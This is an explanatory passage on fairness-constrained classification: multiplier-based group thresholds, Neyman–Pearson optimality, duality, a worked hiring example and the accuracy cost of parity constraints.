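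The choice c′ = p₁ matters when the groups differ in size. Menon and Williamson treat the group cost as fixed at 1/2 for the mean difference, which is correct for the balanced risk. Their formula for s(x) uses the unbalanced risk, and there the matching cost is p₁. Suppose the population is split 90 to 10 and λ′ is 0.2. With c′ = 0.9 the thresholds are 0.52 and 0.32. With c′ = 1/2 they are 0.60 and 0.40, which is stricter for everybody. The reason is that

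E[(g − c′)f] = p₁p₀ × (mean difference) + (p₁ − c′) × (overall acceptance rate)

so any c′ below p₁ adds a charge for accepting people at all. The resulting rule generally makes more mistakes than its disparity requires.

Zeng and colleagues show that with a false-positive cost c, the thresholds start from c instead of 1/2. The rule becomes η > c + tw, where t is the penalty on disparity in units of cost-sensitive error. For two groups of equal size with c = 0.82 and t = 0.05, the thresholds for equal acceptance rates are 0.92 and 0.72. At c = 1/2, the cost-sensitive error is half the ordinary error, so t is λ/2.

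For equal opportunity, the group error counts only people with a positive label. An average over those people equals an average over everybody with weights η/π. If h(x) is the probability that a person with features x and a positive label belongs to group 1, the same subtraction gives

s(x) = [1 − (λ′/π)(h(x) − c′)] × η(x) − c

The correction now multiplies η, as it does in the group thresholds. The matching c′ is group 1's share of the people with a positive label, and the conversion becomes λ = 2λ′c′(1 − c′). For the lender, that share is 0.3/0.525 = 0.57, so λ is 0.49 times λ′.

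### Why no other rule with the same disparity does better

An institution that minimises a penalised total usually wants to know that no other rule with the same disparity makes fewer mistakes. Zeng and colleagues obtain this guarantee from the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, a result about statistical tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933.

A test specifies which outcomes of an experiment will lead the researcher to reject a hypothesis. The researcher limits the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, often to 5%, and wants the highest probability of rejecting a false one within that limit. According to the lemma, the best test ranks outcomes by how much more likely they are if the hypothesis is false than if it is true, and rejects the hypothesis for as many of the top-ranked outcomes as the limit allows.

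Fair classification has the same structure. Accepting a person corresponds to rejecting the null hypothesis on an outcome. The gain is E[f × (2η − 1)], the reduction in error compared with accepting nobody. The constraint is on the disparity, E[f × w]. The main difference is that w is negative in group 0, while a false-alarm probability is never negative, so accepting members of group 0 lowers the disparity and allows more acceptances in group 1.

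The proof takes two steps. Let f* be the best rule for some λ of zero or more, and let f be any other rule. For every person,

(f* − f) × (2η − 1 − λw) ≥ 0

because f* is 1 wherever the second factor is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Averaging over the population and rearranging gives

error of f − error of f* ≥ λ × (disparity of f* − disparity of f)

If f has no more disparity than f*, the right side is zero or more, so f has at least as much error as f*. Reducing disparity below that of f* therefore raises the error by at least λ per unit of disparity. For example, a rule with 0.01 less disparity than f* has an error at least 0.01λ higher.

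This guarantee is one-sided. At λ = 0.25, the lender's thresholds for equal acceptance rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so it accepts everybody in group 0 and only good records in group 1. The disparity is −0.40, and no rule with a disparity of −0.40 or lower makes fewer mistakes. But the lender's most accurate rule has a disparity of 0.30, which is smaller in absolute value, and a lower error. The rule at λ = 0.25 is therefore not the best one under a limit on the absolute disparity. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues restrict λ to the range between zero and the value at which the disparity reaches zero. Within that range, the rule is the best one under such a limit.

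### Several criteria at once

A generalised version of the lemma, which Zeng and colleagues take from statistics textbooks, covers any number of linear constraints. Each constraint has its own multiplier, and the charges add up. Equalised odds limits two disparities, so a person is worth accepting when

2η − 1 > (2a − 1) × [λ₁η/p_{a,1} + λ₂(1 − η)/p_{a,0}]

where λ₁ is the price of a gap in true-positive rates and λ₂ the price of a gap in false-positive rates. Solving for η gives one threshold per group:

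η > [1 + (2a − 1)λ₂/p_{a,0}] / [2 + (2a − 1)(λ₂/p_{a,0} − λ₁/p_{a,1})]

Setting λ₂ to zero gives the rule for equal opportunity, and setting λ₁ to zero gives the rule for predictive equality. (The appendix of Zeng and colleagues omits the factor 2a − 1 from the numerator of this formula, but the version in their main theorem is correct.) Often one multiplier is enough. If the best rule under equal opportunity already keeps the gap in false-positive rates within the limit, λ₂ is zero and the limit on that gap doesn't reduce the lender's accuracy any further.

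Thresholds of this form are not always optimal, although Zeng and colleagues state that they are for every disparity limit above zero if class probabilities vary continuously. Suppose two groups are equally large, half of each group has a positive label, and the groups' true-positive rates and false-positive rates may each differ by at most 0.05. In group 1 the features reveal the label almost perfectly. In group 0 the class probabilities are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, so the most accurate rule for that group accepts 55% of the positives and 45% of the negatives. A single cutoff in group 1 gives either a false-positive rate close to zero or a true-positive rate close to one. Group 0 can then meet the limits only by accepting almost nobody or almost everybody, and the lowest overall error is about 46%. Randomly accepting 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives in group 1, while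 keeping the most accurate rule in group 0, meets the limits with an overall error of 42.5%.

A lottery is possible here because of the values the multipliers can take. At λ₁ = p_{1,1} and λ₂ = −p_{1,0}, the charge for each member of group 1 is η − (1 − η) = 2η − 1. Every decision about group 1 is then a tie, so the analyst can pick any mixture that satisfies the limits. This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' earlier finding that equalised odds may require randomness.

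### Several groups at once

With more than two groups, exact demographic parity requires group thresholds that make all the acceptance rates equal. Zeng and colleagues show that the best thresholds have the form 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), where the t_a sum to zero. With two groups, t₁ = λ and t₀ = −λ.

Yang and colleagues extended the rule to approximate fairness, with one multiplier for each group. Since they compare each group's acceptance rate with that of the whole population, a decision about one person affects every group's disparity. If the rule sees the group, the threshold for group m under demographic parity is

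c + λ_m/p_m − Λ

where Λ is the sum of all the multipliers. A positive λ_m means that the group's acceptance rate is at its upper limit, and a negative one means that it is at its lower limit.

Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, with multipliers 0.06, 0 and −0.02, and c is 1/2. The thresholds are then 0.58, 0.46 and 0.36. The middle group's threshold is below 1/2 even though the group is within its limits. Accepting more of its members raises the overall acceptance rate, moving it closer to the largest group's rate and further from the smallest group's. The first effect matters more because the largest group's multiplier is larger in absolute value.

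Adding the same multiple of p_m to every λ_m leaves all the thresholds unchanged, so one multiplier is redundant and three groups need only two independent multipliers. With two groups, one is enough, and the rule reduces to the one that Menon and Williamson derived.

Groups can also overlap, as when an employer must treat people alike by race and by sex. Yang and colleagues distinguish *intersectional* fairness, which treats every combination, such as Black women, as a separate group, from *independent* fairness, which applies the limits to race and to sex separately. Independent fairness is weaker. Suppose an employer has equally many applicants in each combination and accepts all Black women, all white men and nobody else. Its acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each sex, even though it rejects every Black man and every white woman.

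Under intersectional fairness, the optimal rule has a separate threshold for each combination of race and sex. Under independent fairness, it adds a correction for race and a correction for sex to a threshold of 0.5. If the correction for race is 0.05 up or down and the one for sex is 0.03 up or down, the four thresholds are 0.58, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.42, and the thresholds for the two sexes differ by 0.06 within each race.

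For a rule that does not use group membership, the correction to the threshold is a weighted sum of the probabilities that a person with given features belongs to each group and has each label. Equalised odds has the same structure, with one multiplier for each group's true-positive rate and another for its false-positive rate. (Yang and colleagues' printed formula for this case divides the false-positive term twice by the share of people in the group with a negative label, but it should do so only once.) The number of multipliers grows quickly. With five racial categories and two sexes, demographic parity needs seven multipliers under independent fairness and ten under intersectional fairness, and equalised odds needs twice as many.

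## How the multiplier sets the trade-off, with a worked example

With two groups and one fairness criterion, the best rule depends on a single unknown, the multiplier λ. An institution usually starts with a disparity it will tolerate and needs to find the λ that produces it. An example with a population small enough to work by hand shows how λ and the disparity correspond and where a simple search for λ fails.

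### The population

An employer has 1,000 applicants, 600 in group 1 and 400 in group 0, and must decide whom to interview. A positive label means the applicant would do the job well. Using its information, the employer sorts each group into three bands, and everyone in a band has the same class probability η.

| Group | η | People | Decision without a fairness requirement | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
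| 1 | 0.9 | 240 | accept | 24 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 180 | accept | 72 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 180 | refuse | 36 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 80 | accept | 8 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 160 | refuse | 64 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 160 | refuse | 16 |

The most accurate rule accepts 420 of the 600 people in group 1 (70%) and 80 of the 400 in group 0 (20%), so the disparity in acceptance rates is 0.50. It makes 220 expected mistakes, an error of 22.0%. The base rates are 60% and 38%, so the gap in acceptance rates is more than twice the gap in base rates. The threshold of 1/2 falls between the two groups' middle bands, so the rule accepts group 1's middle band and rejects group 0's, even though their probabilities differ only modestly.

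### What each change costs

To narrow the gap, the employer can accept people in group 0 whom it would otherwise refuse, or refuse people in group 1 whom it would otherwise accept. Each additional acceptance in group 0 raises that group's acceptance rate by 1/400, or 0.0025. If the person has η = 0.4, accepting them raises the expected number of mistakes by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which adds 0.0002 to the error rate. The error rate therefore rises by 0.0002/0.0025 = 0.08 per unit of disparity removed.

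| Change | Added error per person | Disparity removed per person | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept from group 0, η = 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00250 | 0.08 |
| Refuse from group 1, η = 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.00167 | 0.12 |
| Accept from group 0, η = 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.00250 | 0.32 |
| Refuse from group 1, η = 0.9 | 0.0008 | 0.00167 | 0.48 |

The bands at 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from 1/2, so changing a decision in either one adds the same number of mistakes on average. Changing the acceptance rate by a given amount adds more mistakes in group 1, because that group is larger and each changed decision moves its acceptance rate less.

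In general, changing a person's prediction loses (2η − 1)/w in accuracy per unit of disparity removed, where w is the person's weight in the disparity. Zeng and colleagues build their most general result on this ratio. At a multiplier λ, the best rule makes every change whose ratio is below λ and none whose ratio is above it. When the ratio equals λ, making the change and not making it are equally good.

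### The lowest error at each disparity

An employer that wants less disparity should start with the changes that add the least error per unit of disparity removed. Accepting the whole 0.4 band in group 0 raises that group's acceptance rate from 20% to 60%. The disparity falls from 0.50 to 0.10, and the error rises by 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.032, from 22% to 25.2%.

The next change, in order of added error, is to refuse people in group 1's 0.6 band. Exact parity requires group 1's acceptance rate to fall from 70% to 60%, so the employer must refuse 60 of the 180 people in the band. It cannot tell them apart, so it chooses the 60 at random. This adds 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 to the error, which reaches 26.4%.

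| Disparity limit | Changes from the most accurate rule | Error | Cost of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | none | 22.0% | 0 |
| 0.20 | accept 120 of the 160 in group 0's 0.4 band | 24.4% | 2.4 points |
| 0.10 | accept all 160 | 25.2% | 3.2 points |
| 0.05 | also refuse 30 of the 180 in group 1's 0.6 band | 25.8% | 3.8 points |
| 0 | refuse 60 of the 180 | 26.4% | 4.4 points |

A different criterion changes how much error each adjustment adds and where the employer stops. Under the four-fifths rule, group 0's acceptance rate must be at least 80% of group 1's. If the employer leaves group 1 at 70%, group 0 needs 56%, or 224 people, which means accepting 144 of the 160 people in the 0.4 band. The error is then 24.9%. Refusing people in group 1 would also raise the ratio, but it would add 0.15 to the error rate for each unit of reduction in 0.8 × q₁ − q₀, while accepting people in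 group 0 adds only 0.08, so the employer changes nothing in group 1.

Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among applicants who would do the job well. The most accurate rule accepts 90% of them in group 1 and 47% in group 0. Accepting everyone in group 0's 0.4 band raises that group's rate to 89.5%, which nearly closes the gap. Refusing about three people from group 1's 0.6 band closes the rest, and the error is 25.3%. Predictive equality has a slightly lower error of 25.0%. It is met by accepting 152 of the 160 people in group 0's 0.4 band, which equalises the false-positive rates at 40%. The errors are close because, under every criterion, most of the change comes from accepting people in this same band.

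### Sweeping the multiplier

An analyst who doesn't know how much error each unit of disparity reduction adds might try many values of λ, find the rule that minimises error + λ × disparity for each, and pick the one with the desired disparity. For demographic parity in this population, the sweep gives the following results.

| λ | Disparity of the best rule | Error | Error + λ × disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
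| 0 | 0.50 | 22.0% | 0.220 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 22.0% | 0.245 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 25.2% | 0.262 |
| 0.12 | anything from 0.10 to −0.20 | 25.2% to 28.8% | 0.264 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | 28.8% | 0.248 |
| 0.40 | −0.60 | 41.6% | 0.176 |

The disparity is 0.50 for λ below 0.08, 0.10 for λ between 0.08 and 0.12, and −0.20 for λ between 0.12 and 0.32. It becomes more negative once λ passes 0.32. A grid search that misses the exact values 0.08 and 0.12 therefore won't find a rule with a disparity of 0.20 or zero, however fine the grid.

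The sweep also overshoots parity, as it did for the lender. The rule at λ = 0.20 has an absolute disparity of 0.20 and an error of 28.8%, while the best rule with an absolute disparity of at most 0.20 has an error of 24.4%.

Penalising the absolute disparity prevents the overshoot. Suppose the employer minimises error + λ × |disparity|. If λ is below 0.08, any change would add more error than it removes in penalty. Between 0.08 and 0.12, the employer accepts group 0's 0.4 band and stops at a disparity of 0.10. Above 0.12, it goes on to exact parity and stays there however large λ becomes, because any step past zero would increase both the error and the penalty. At λ = 0.20, error plus penalty is 0.264 at exact parity, 0.272 at a disparity of 0.10, and 0.328 at a disparity of −0.20.

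The absolute penalty works like a pair of multipliers, one on an upper limit and one on a lower limit. At a weight of 0.20, the employer puts 0.16 on the upper limit and 0.04 on the lower one. The difference, 0.12, is the accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed by the last change that parity requires. Raising the weight further adds the same amount to both multipliers, so the difference stays at 0.12 and the decisions don't change.

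With the absolute penalty, the employer can't minimise the objective by considering each applicant separately, because the absolute value of a sum is not a sum over individuals. In practice, the analyst finds the right signed multiplier and then breaks the ties.

### The multiplier as the slope of the frontier

Let T(δ) be the lowest error among rules whose disparity is at most δ. In the example, T has two sloping pieces and a flat one:

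- from δ = 0 to 0.10, T(δ) = 0.264 − 0.12δ
- from δ = 0.10 to 0.50, T(δ) = 0.260 − 0.08δ
- above δ = 0.50, T(δ) = 0.220

Each slope is −λ, so the multiplier λ is the rate at which error rises when the employer sets a slightly stricter disparity limit. At λ = 0.12, lowering the limit by one percentage point adds 0.12 percentage points of error, or 1.2 mistakes per 1,000 decisions.

This holds for every population because of the inequality behind the Neyman–Pearson argument. A rule with less disparity than the best rule for λ must have at least λ more error for each unit of disparity below that rule's. On a graph with disparity on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis, the straight line of slope −λ through the best rule for λ therefore lies on or below the whole frontier and touches it at that rule. Where the frontier is smooth, this line is its tangent, so the frontier's slope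 at that rule is −λ.

At a corner, several lines can touch. In the example, every λ from 0.08 to 0.12 gives the same rule, with a disparity of 0.10. Relaxing the disparity limit from there would reduce error by 0.08 per unit, while tightening it would increase error by 0.12 per unit. An analyst who reports a single multiplier at a corner should say which of these two rates it is.

Because λ is the slope, the accuracy lost is the area under the graph of λ against disparity, from the chosen disparity limit up to the disparity of the unconstrained rule. In the example, the area for exact parity is 0.40 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.044, which is the 4.4 points lost.

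The same calculation works when class probabilities vary continuously. Suppose two groups are equal in size, with class probabilities spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0. The thresholds under demographic parity are 1/2 + λ and 1/2 − λ, so the acceptance rates are (0.5 − λ)/0.8 and (0.3 + λ)/0.8. The disparity is their difference:

disparity = 0.25 − 2.5λ

Solving for λ gives the price at each limit, λ = 0.1 − 0.4δ, and the area under it from δ to 0.25 is

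cost of fairness = 0.2 × (0.25 − δ)²

Exact parity lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. Halving the disparity lowers it by only 0.31 points, a quarter as much. Here the accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed rises from zero to 0.1 at exact parity. It starts at zero because the first people whose decisions change have class probabilities very close to 1/2. In the employer's population nobody is that close, so the loss per unit starts at 0.08.

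### Why a penalty can stand in for a limit

The employer's problem with a hard limit is a *linear program*, which minimises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The six unknowns are the acceptance probabilities of the six bands. The error and the disparity are weighted sums of these probabilities, and each probability must lie between 0 and 1. Menon and Williamson showed that the problem always has this form when the features can take only finitely many values.

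Every linear program has a companion problem, its *dual*, whose unknowns are prices. Here the dual has one price that matters, λ. To see how it works, take any rule whose disparity is at most δ, and any λ of zero or more. Because the disparity minus δ is zero or negative,

error ≥ error + λ × (disparity − δ)

The right side is at least as large as its minimum over all possible rules, whether or not they meet the limit. The analyst can easily compute that minimum by solving the penalised problem one person at a time and subtracting λδ from its minimum value. Each λ therefore gives a lower bound on the error of any rule that meets the limit.

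The last column of the sweep lists these bounds for exact parity, where δ = 0. The bound is 24.5% at λ = 0.05, 26.2% at 0.10, 26.4% at 0.12, and 24.8% at 0.20. The highest bound, 26.4%, equals the error of the rule with the random refusals. This proves that no rule with equal acceptance rates has a lower error, and anyone can check the proof without searching through other rules.

By *strong duality*, a theorem about linear programs, the best bound equals the lowest achievable error whenever some rule meets the limit. For demographic parity, accepting everybody meets the limit. Menon and Williamson note that the duality is subtler when the features can take infinitely many values.

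They also warn that under strong duality the two problems give the same error, but the rules may differ. A rule that minimises the penalised total at the right λ can still violate the limit. In the example, λ = 0.12 is right for exact parity, but the employer can accept all, none or any share of group 1's 0.6 band without changing the penalised total. Their extreme case is a population in which the features predict the label and the group with the same probabilities. If each kind of mistake has the same cost in both tasks, every rule has the same penalised total at the right λ, so the penalty can't be used to choose between rules, although the limit still excludes most of them.

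### Finding the multiplier for a given limit

Searching for λ is simple because the disparity never rises as λ increases. Each person has a value of λ at which the best decision about them changes. When λ passes that value, a member of group 1 goes from accepted to refused, or a member of group 0 goes from refused to accepted, and either change lowers the disparity.

Zeng and colleagues prove this for every linear disparity measure, and they also show that the error never falls as λ moves away from zero in either direction. The best multiplier for a limit δ is therefore the one closest to zero that meets it:

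λ(δ) = the λ with the smallest |λ| for which |disparity| ≤ δ

If the unconstrained rule already meets the limit, λ is zero. If it favours group 1 by more than δ, λ is positive, and if it favours group 0 by more than δ, λ is negative. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses the same rule, but expresses the thresholds in *log-odds*, log(η/(1 − η)), which many trained models produce before converting their output to a probability. The log-odds threshold for group a is

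log[(p_a + (2a − 1)λ)/(p_a − (2a − 1)λ)]

At λ = 0.12, the employer's thresholds are 0.60 and 0.35 in probabilities and 0.41 and −0.62 in log-odds.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, give a direct formula for the multiplier. It is the λ that minimises

E[(2η − 1 − λw)₊] + δ|λ|

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The formula is the dual problem again. At a price of λ, accepting a person has a net benefit of 2η − 1 − λw, and the best rule collects the positive benefits and refuses everyone else. The smallest penalised total is therefore π minus the first term, where π is the population's base rate. Subtracting δ|λ| gives the lower bound on the error, so the λ that minimises the formula is the λ with the highest bound.

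For the employer with a limit of 0.05, the formula takes these values:

| λ | First term | 0.05 × λ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.292 | 0 | 0.292 |
| 0.08 | 0.252 | 0.004 | 0.256 |
| 0.12 | 0.248 | 0.006 | 0.254 |
| 0.20 | 0.264 | 0.010 | 0.274 |

The function reaches its minimum, 0.254, at λ = 0.12. Subtracting this from π gives 0.512 − 0.254 = 0.258, the same 25.8% error found by counting people. The function is convex in the single variable λ, however many features the employer has. As λ rises, the first term falls at a rate equal to the disparity, so the sum stops falling when the disparity has dropped to δ.

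When the limit is exactly 0.10, the sum is the same for every λ from 0.08 to 0.12, and Hou and Zhang take the value closest to zero, 0.08. They also show that when the multiplier is nonzero, the best rule has an absolute disparity of exactly δ. If an analyst's rule has a nonzero multiplier and a disparity well below the limit, either the rule loses accuracy unnecessarily or the analyst has handled a tie badly.

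### How large the multiplier can be

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* shows that, if the unconstrained rule favours group 1, it is enough under demographic parity to search for the multiplier between zero and the larger group's share of the population. Under equal opportunity, the upper end is the larger of p_{1,1} and p_{0,1}, the fractions of the whole population that are in each group and have a positive label. For the employer, these upper limits are 0.60 and 0.36.

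The search range for λ can be narrower for demographic parity. The rule accepts everyone in group 0 once λ reaches p₀, and it refuses everyone in group 1 once λ reaches p₁. Either event brings the disparity to zero or below, so the search can stop at the smaller group share, which is 0.40 for the employer.

Hou and Zhang give a similar refinement for equal opportunity, where the multiplier never exceeds the share of the population that is in the favoured group and has a positive label. At that value the favoured group's threshold is one. (The general formula in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, one divided by the smallest absolute weight, doesn't reduce to its stated limit for equal opportunity. For the employer it gives 1.8 instead of 0.36. Both ranges contain the answer, but the narrower one saves work.)

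These ranges also bound the accuracy lost to fairness. If a minority makes up 5% of the population and the rule may use group membership, removing disparity in acceptance rates adds at most 0.05 to overall error per unit removed, even at exact parity. This bound is small partly because the mistakes affect few people and the error rate is averaged over everyone.

Hou and Zhang also derive the bound |λ| ≤ 1/δ, which holds whether or not the rule can use group membership. The best rule accepts only people for whom 2η − 1 is at least λw. When λ is positive, the average of λw over the whole population, counting each refused person as zero, is λδ, because the best rule's disparity is δ. The average of 2η − 1, taken in the same way, is at least λδ and at most one, so λ is at most 1/δ. At a limit of 0.05 the bound is 20, which is far too loose to help the employer. If the rule cannot use group membership,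 its multiplier may grow like 1/δ.

### Why each further cut costs at least as much

In the example, the extra error per unit of disparity removed rises from 0.08 to 0.12 as the disparity falls. This rate can never decrease as the disparity falls, because the frontier is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points lies on or above the curve. To prove convexity, suppose we have the best rule at each of two disparity limits and toss a coin for each applicant to choose which rule to apply. The mixture's error and disparity are the averages of the two rules' errors and disparities. The mixture therefore satisfies the average of the two limits, so the best rule at that limit has an error no higher than the mixture's.

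If the employer mixes its most accurate rule with its exact-parity rule in equal parts, it gets a disparity of 0.25 and an error of 24.2%. The best rule with a disparity of 0.25 has an error of 24.0%, because it makes only the change that adds less error.

Because the frontier is convex, a few points on it bound the rest. If exact parity lowers accuracy by 4.4 points, halving the disparity lowers it by at most 2.2. If the first half of the reduction in disparity lowers accuracy by 2 points, the second half lowers it by at least 2 more. An estimated frontier that isn't convex contains an error or comes from a method that doesn't find the best rules.

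Menon and Williamson proved convexity for measures that are equivalent to a cost-sensitive error and cautioned that the result does not cover the disparate impact ratio. The employer's population shows how convexity fails for the ratio. Raising the ratio from 0.29 to 0.857 means accepting people in group 0's 0.4 band, which adds 0.056 of error per unit of ratio. Beyond that point the employer refuses people in group 1's 0.6 band. The ratio is then 0.6/q₁, and the error added per unit of ratio starts at 0.098 and falls to 0.072 as the ratio approaches one. This rate falls because the same reduction in q₁ raises the ratio by more when q₁ is smaller. The rule about halving therefore does not apply to ratios.

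T(δ) is the lowest error among rules with a disparity of *at most* δ, so it is flat beyond 0.50 in the example. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) plots this curve beside one that gives the lowest loss among classifiers with *exactly* the stated gap. The second curve falls and then rises, because a very large gap requires bad decisions. To reach a disparity of exactly 0.70, the employer would have to refuse the 80 best applicants in group 0, and its error would be 28.4%.

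An employer whose current rule lies above the frontier can reduce error or disparity without increasing the other. Suppose its rule has a disparity of 0.30 and an error of 25.0%. The lowest possible error at that disparity is 23.6%, and the lowest possible disparity at that error is 0.125. The employer can move to either of these points, or to any point on the frontier between them, without making either measure worse. Beyond that range, it can lower one measure only by raising the other above its current level.

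### Ties and lotteries

The frontier includes every disparity from 0 to 0.50, but the sweep produced only two of them. The others come from ties, where the employer is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a band. At λ = 0.08 the tie is in group 0's 0.4 band, and accepting different shares of it produces every disparity between 0.50 and 0.10. At λ = 0.12 the tie is in group 1's 0.6 band, and the disparity can be anything from 0.10 to −0.20.

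Zeng and colleagues give a recipe for choosing the share when group 1 is the favoured group. Find the multiplier λ for the limit. Compute the disparity when the rule refuses everybody at the tie, and call it D₀. Compute also the lowest and highest disparities that any treatment of the ties can produce, D_min and D_max. Then there are two cases:

- If δ is at most D₀, accept tied members of group 0 with probability (D₀ − δ)/(D₀ − D_min).
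- If δ is above D₀, accept tied members of group 1 with probability (δ − D₀)/(D_max − D₀).

For exact parity, λ = 0.12, D₀ = −0.20 and D_max = 0.10. The second case applies, and the probability is 0.20/0.30 = 2/3, so the employer refuses a third of the band. For a limit of 0.20, λ = 0.08, D₀ = 0.50 and D_min = 0.10. The first case applies, and the probability is 0.30/0.40 = 3/4, which corresponds to 120 of the 160 people.

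Exact parity would give an error of 35.2% without a lottery, compared with 26.4% with one. If the employer must treat everyone in a band alike, the two groups can have equal acceptance rates only at 0%, 40%, 60% and 100%, and 40% gives the lowest error. To reach it, the employer accepts the 240 people at 0.9 in group 1 and the 160 people at 0.4 in group 0. It rejects the 80 people at 0.9 in group 0, the strongest applicants in the group that the requirement was meant to help, because accepting them too would raise that group's rate to 60%.

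Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that group thresholds with randomisation at the thresholds are optimal for a broad class of exact fairness constraints, without assuming that class probabilities vary continuously. His example of a case where randomising is necessary has three kinds of people:

| Share of population | η | Share of these people in group 1 |
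|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | all |
| 1/6 | 1 | none |

The rule should refuse the people with η = 0 and accept those with η = 1, so it accepts 40% of group 0. Group 1's rate depends on the people with η = 1/2. Accepting all of them gives a rate of 57% and accepting none gives zero, so matching 40% requires a lottery that accepts each of them with probability 0.7. Alabdulmohsin gives the probability as 1/2, but that produces a rate of 29%. With probability 0.7, the error is 1/6, the same as without a fairness requirement, because either decision is equally accurate for people with η = 1/2. If the rule had to treat identical people identically, it could reach parity only by accepting or refusing everybody, with an error of at least 1/3.

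In that example, parity requires no loss of accuracy because the unconstrained rule has ties of its own. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) handles these ties by using the smallest and largest disparities among all rules with the lowest possible error. If the range between them includes a disparity within the limit, the multiplier is zero. An analyst who computes the disparity of only one of these lowest-error rules, for example the one that refuses everybody with η = 1/2, can report a loss of accuracy where there is none.

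There is a second way to find the best rule under exact demographic parity, which uses the acceptance rate instead of a multiplier. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) shows that, for a fixed common acceptance rate r, the most accurate rule accepts the top fraction r of each group, with a lottery inside the band where the cutoff falls. The error is then a convex, piecewise linear function of r, so the analyst only has to find its lowest point. For the employer:

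| Common acceptance rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 51.2% | 35.2% | 27.2% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 48.8% |

The lowest point is at 60%, which matches the multiplier's answer. The table also shows that the error changes by only 0.8 points between 40% and 60%, which the multiplier does not show. At a common rate of 40%, the employer accepts everyone at 0.9 in both groups and half of group 0's 0.4 band. It interviews 400 people instead of 600, with eight more expected mistakes. If interviews are expensive, it may prefer the lower rate.

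## What makes the accuracy cost large or small

Exact parity in acceptance rates lowers the employer's accuracy by 4.4 points and the lender's by 6, although the employer starts with the wider gap (0.50 against 0.30). The employer loses less accuracy because it only has to change decisions about people with class probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, which are close to the threshold of 1/2. The lender has to accept people with a class probability of 0.3.

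### The people whose decisions change

Let f₀ be the most accurate rule without a fairness requirement, and let f be any other rule. The error of a rule is π + E[f × (1 − 2η)], so

error of f − error of f₀ = E[(f − f₀) × (1 − 2η)]

People whom both rules treat alike add nothing to this average. If f refuses somebody whom f₀ accepts, then f − f₀ is −1 and 1 − 2η is negative, so the person adds 2η − 1. If f accepts somebody whom f₀ refuses, the person adds 1 − 2η. Either way the contribution is |2η − 1|, and the cost of fairness is

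cost = E[|2η − 1| × s]

where s is the probability that the person's decision changes. Without lotteries, s is 0 or 1. The employer changes 160 decisions at η = 0.4 and 60 at η = 0.6, and each adds 0.2 expected mistakes, so it makes 44 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. The lender changes 150 decisions, and each adds 0.4.

Menon and Williamson prove this formula as their Proposition 9. They write |η − c| instead of |2η − 1| because they use the cost-sensitive error. The proposition also identifies whose decisions change. With g(x) for the probability of belonging to group 1, and with λ′ and c′ as in the general form of the rule, the decision about a person changes when

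(η − c) × (η − c − λ′(g − c′)) < 0

If λ′ is positive, the penalty reverses a decision only when η − c and g − c′ have the same sign and λ′|g − c′| is larger than |η − c|. The people affected are therefore those who look like positives in group 1 or negatives in group 0. A person who is probably positive and probably in group 0 stays accepted however large λ′ is.

Fairness thus reduces accuracy more when the two probabilities rise and fall together. Menon and Williamson call the opposite situation *disalignment*. They also use that word for the quantity inside the average in Proposition 9, which is confusing because that quantity is positive only for people whose two probabilities lie on the same side of their thresholds.

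Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) prove in *Fairness May Backfire* that, when the rule can use group membership, the threshold never falls in the group that the unconstrained rule favours and never rises in the other group. This holds for demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality. The disadvantaged group's acceptance rate can therefore only rise or stay the same, but its error rate may rise too. At exact parity, the employer's error rate rises from 22% to 30% in group 0 and from 22% to 24% in group 1.

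### The disparity that costs nothing

A limit that the unconstrained rule already meets has no cost. Menon and Williamson's Proposition 8 explains how much disparity that rule has. As in their treatment of the penalty, they score the accept-or-refuse decisions as guesses about group membership, so a larger group error means a fairer rule. The group error of f₀ has two parts:

group error of f₀ = lowest possible group error + E[|g − c′| × d]

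Here d is 1 for people whose η and g lie on opposite sides of their thresholds, and 0 for everyone else. The average on the right is the disalignment, which is large when many people are likely positives from group 0 or likely negatives from group 1. Because Menon and Williamson symmetrise their fairness measure, they also compute the group error of the reversed rule and keep the smaller error.

The lowest possible group error depends on how well the features reveal the group. Menon and Williamson write it as minus an *f-divergence*, a measure of the difference between two distributions that averages a convex function of the ratio of their probabilities. The two distributions here are the features of group 1 and the features of group 0. With the function they choose, the lowest possible group error works out to

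E[min((1 − c′)g, c′(1 − g))]

If the features have the same distribution in both groups, g equals p₁ for everyone, every rule has equal acceptance rates, and parity does not reduce accuracy. If the features reveal the group exactly, the lowest possible group error is zero, and disalignment accounts for all of the free fairness.

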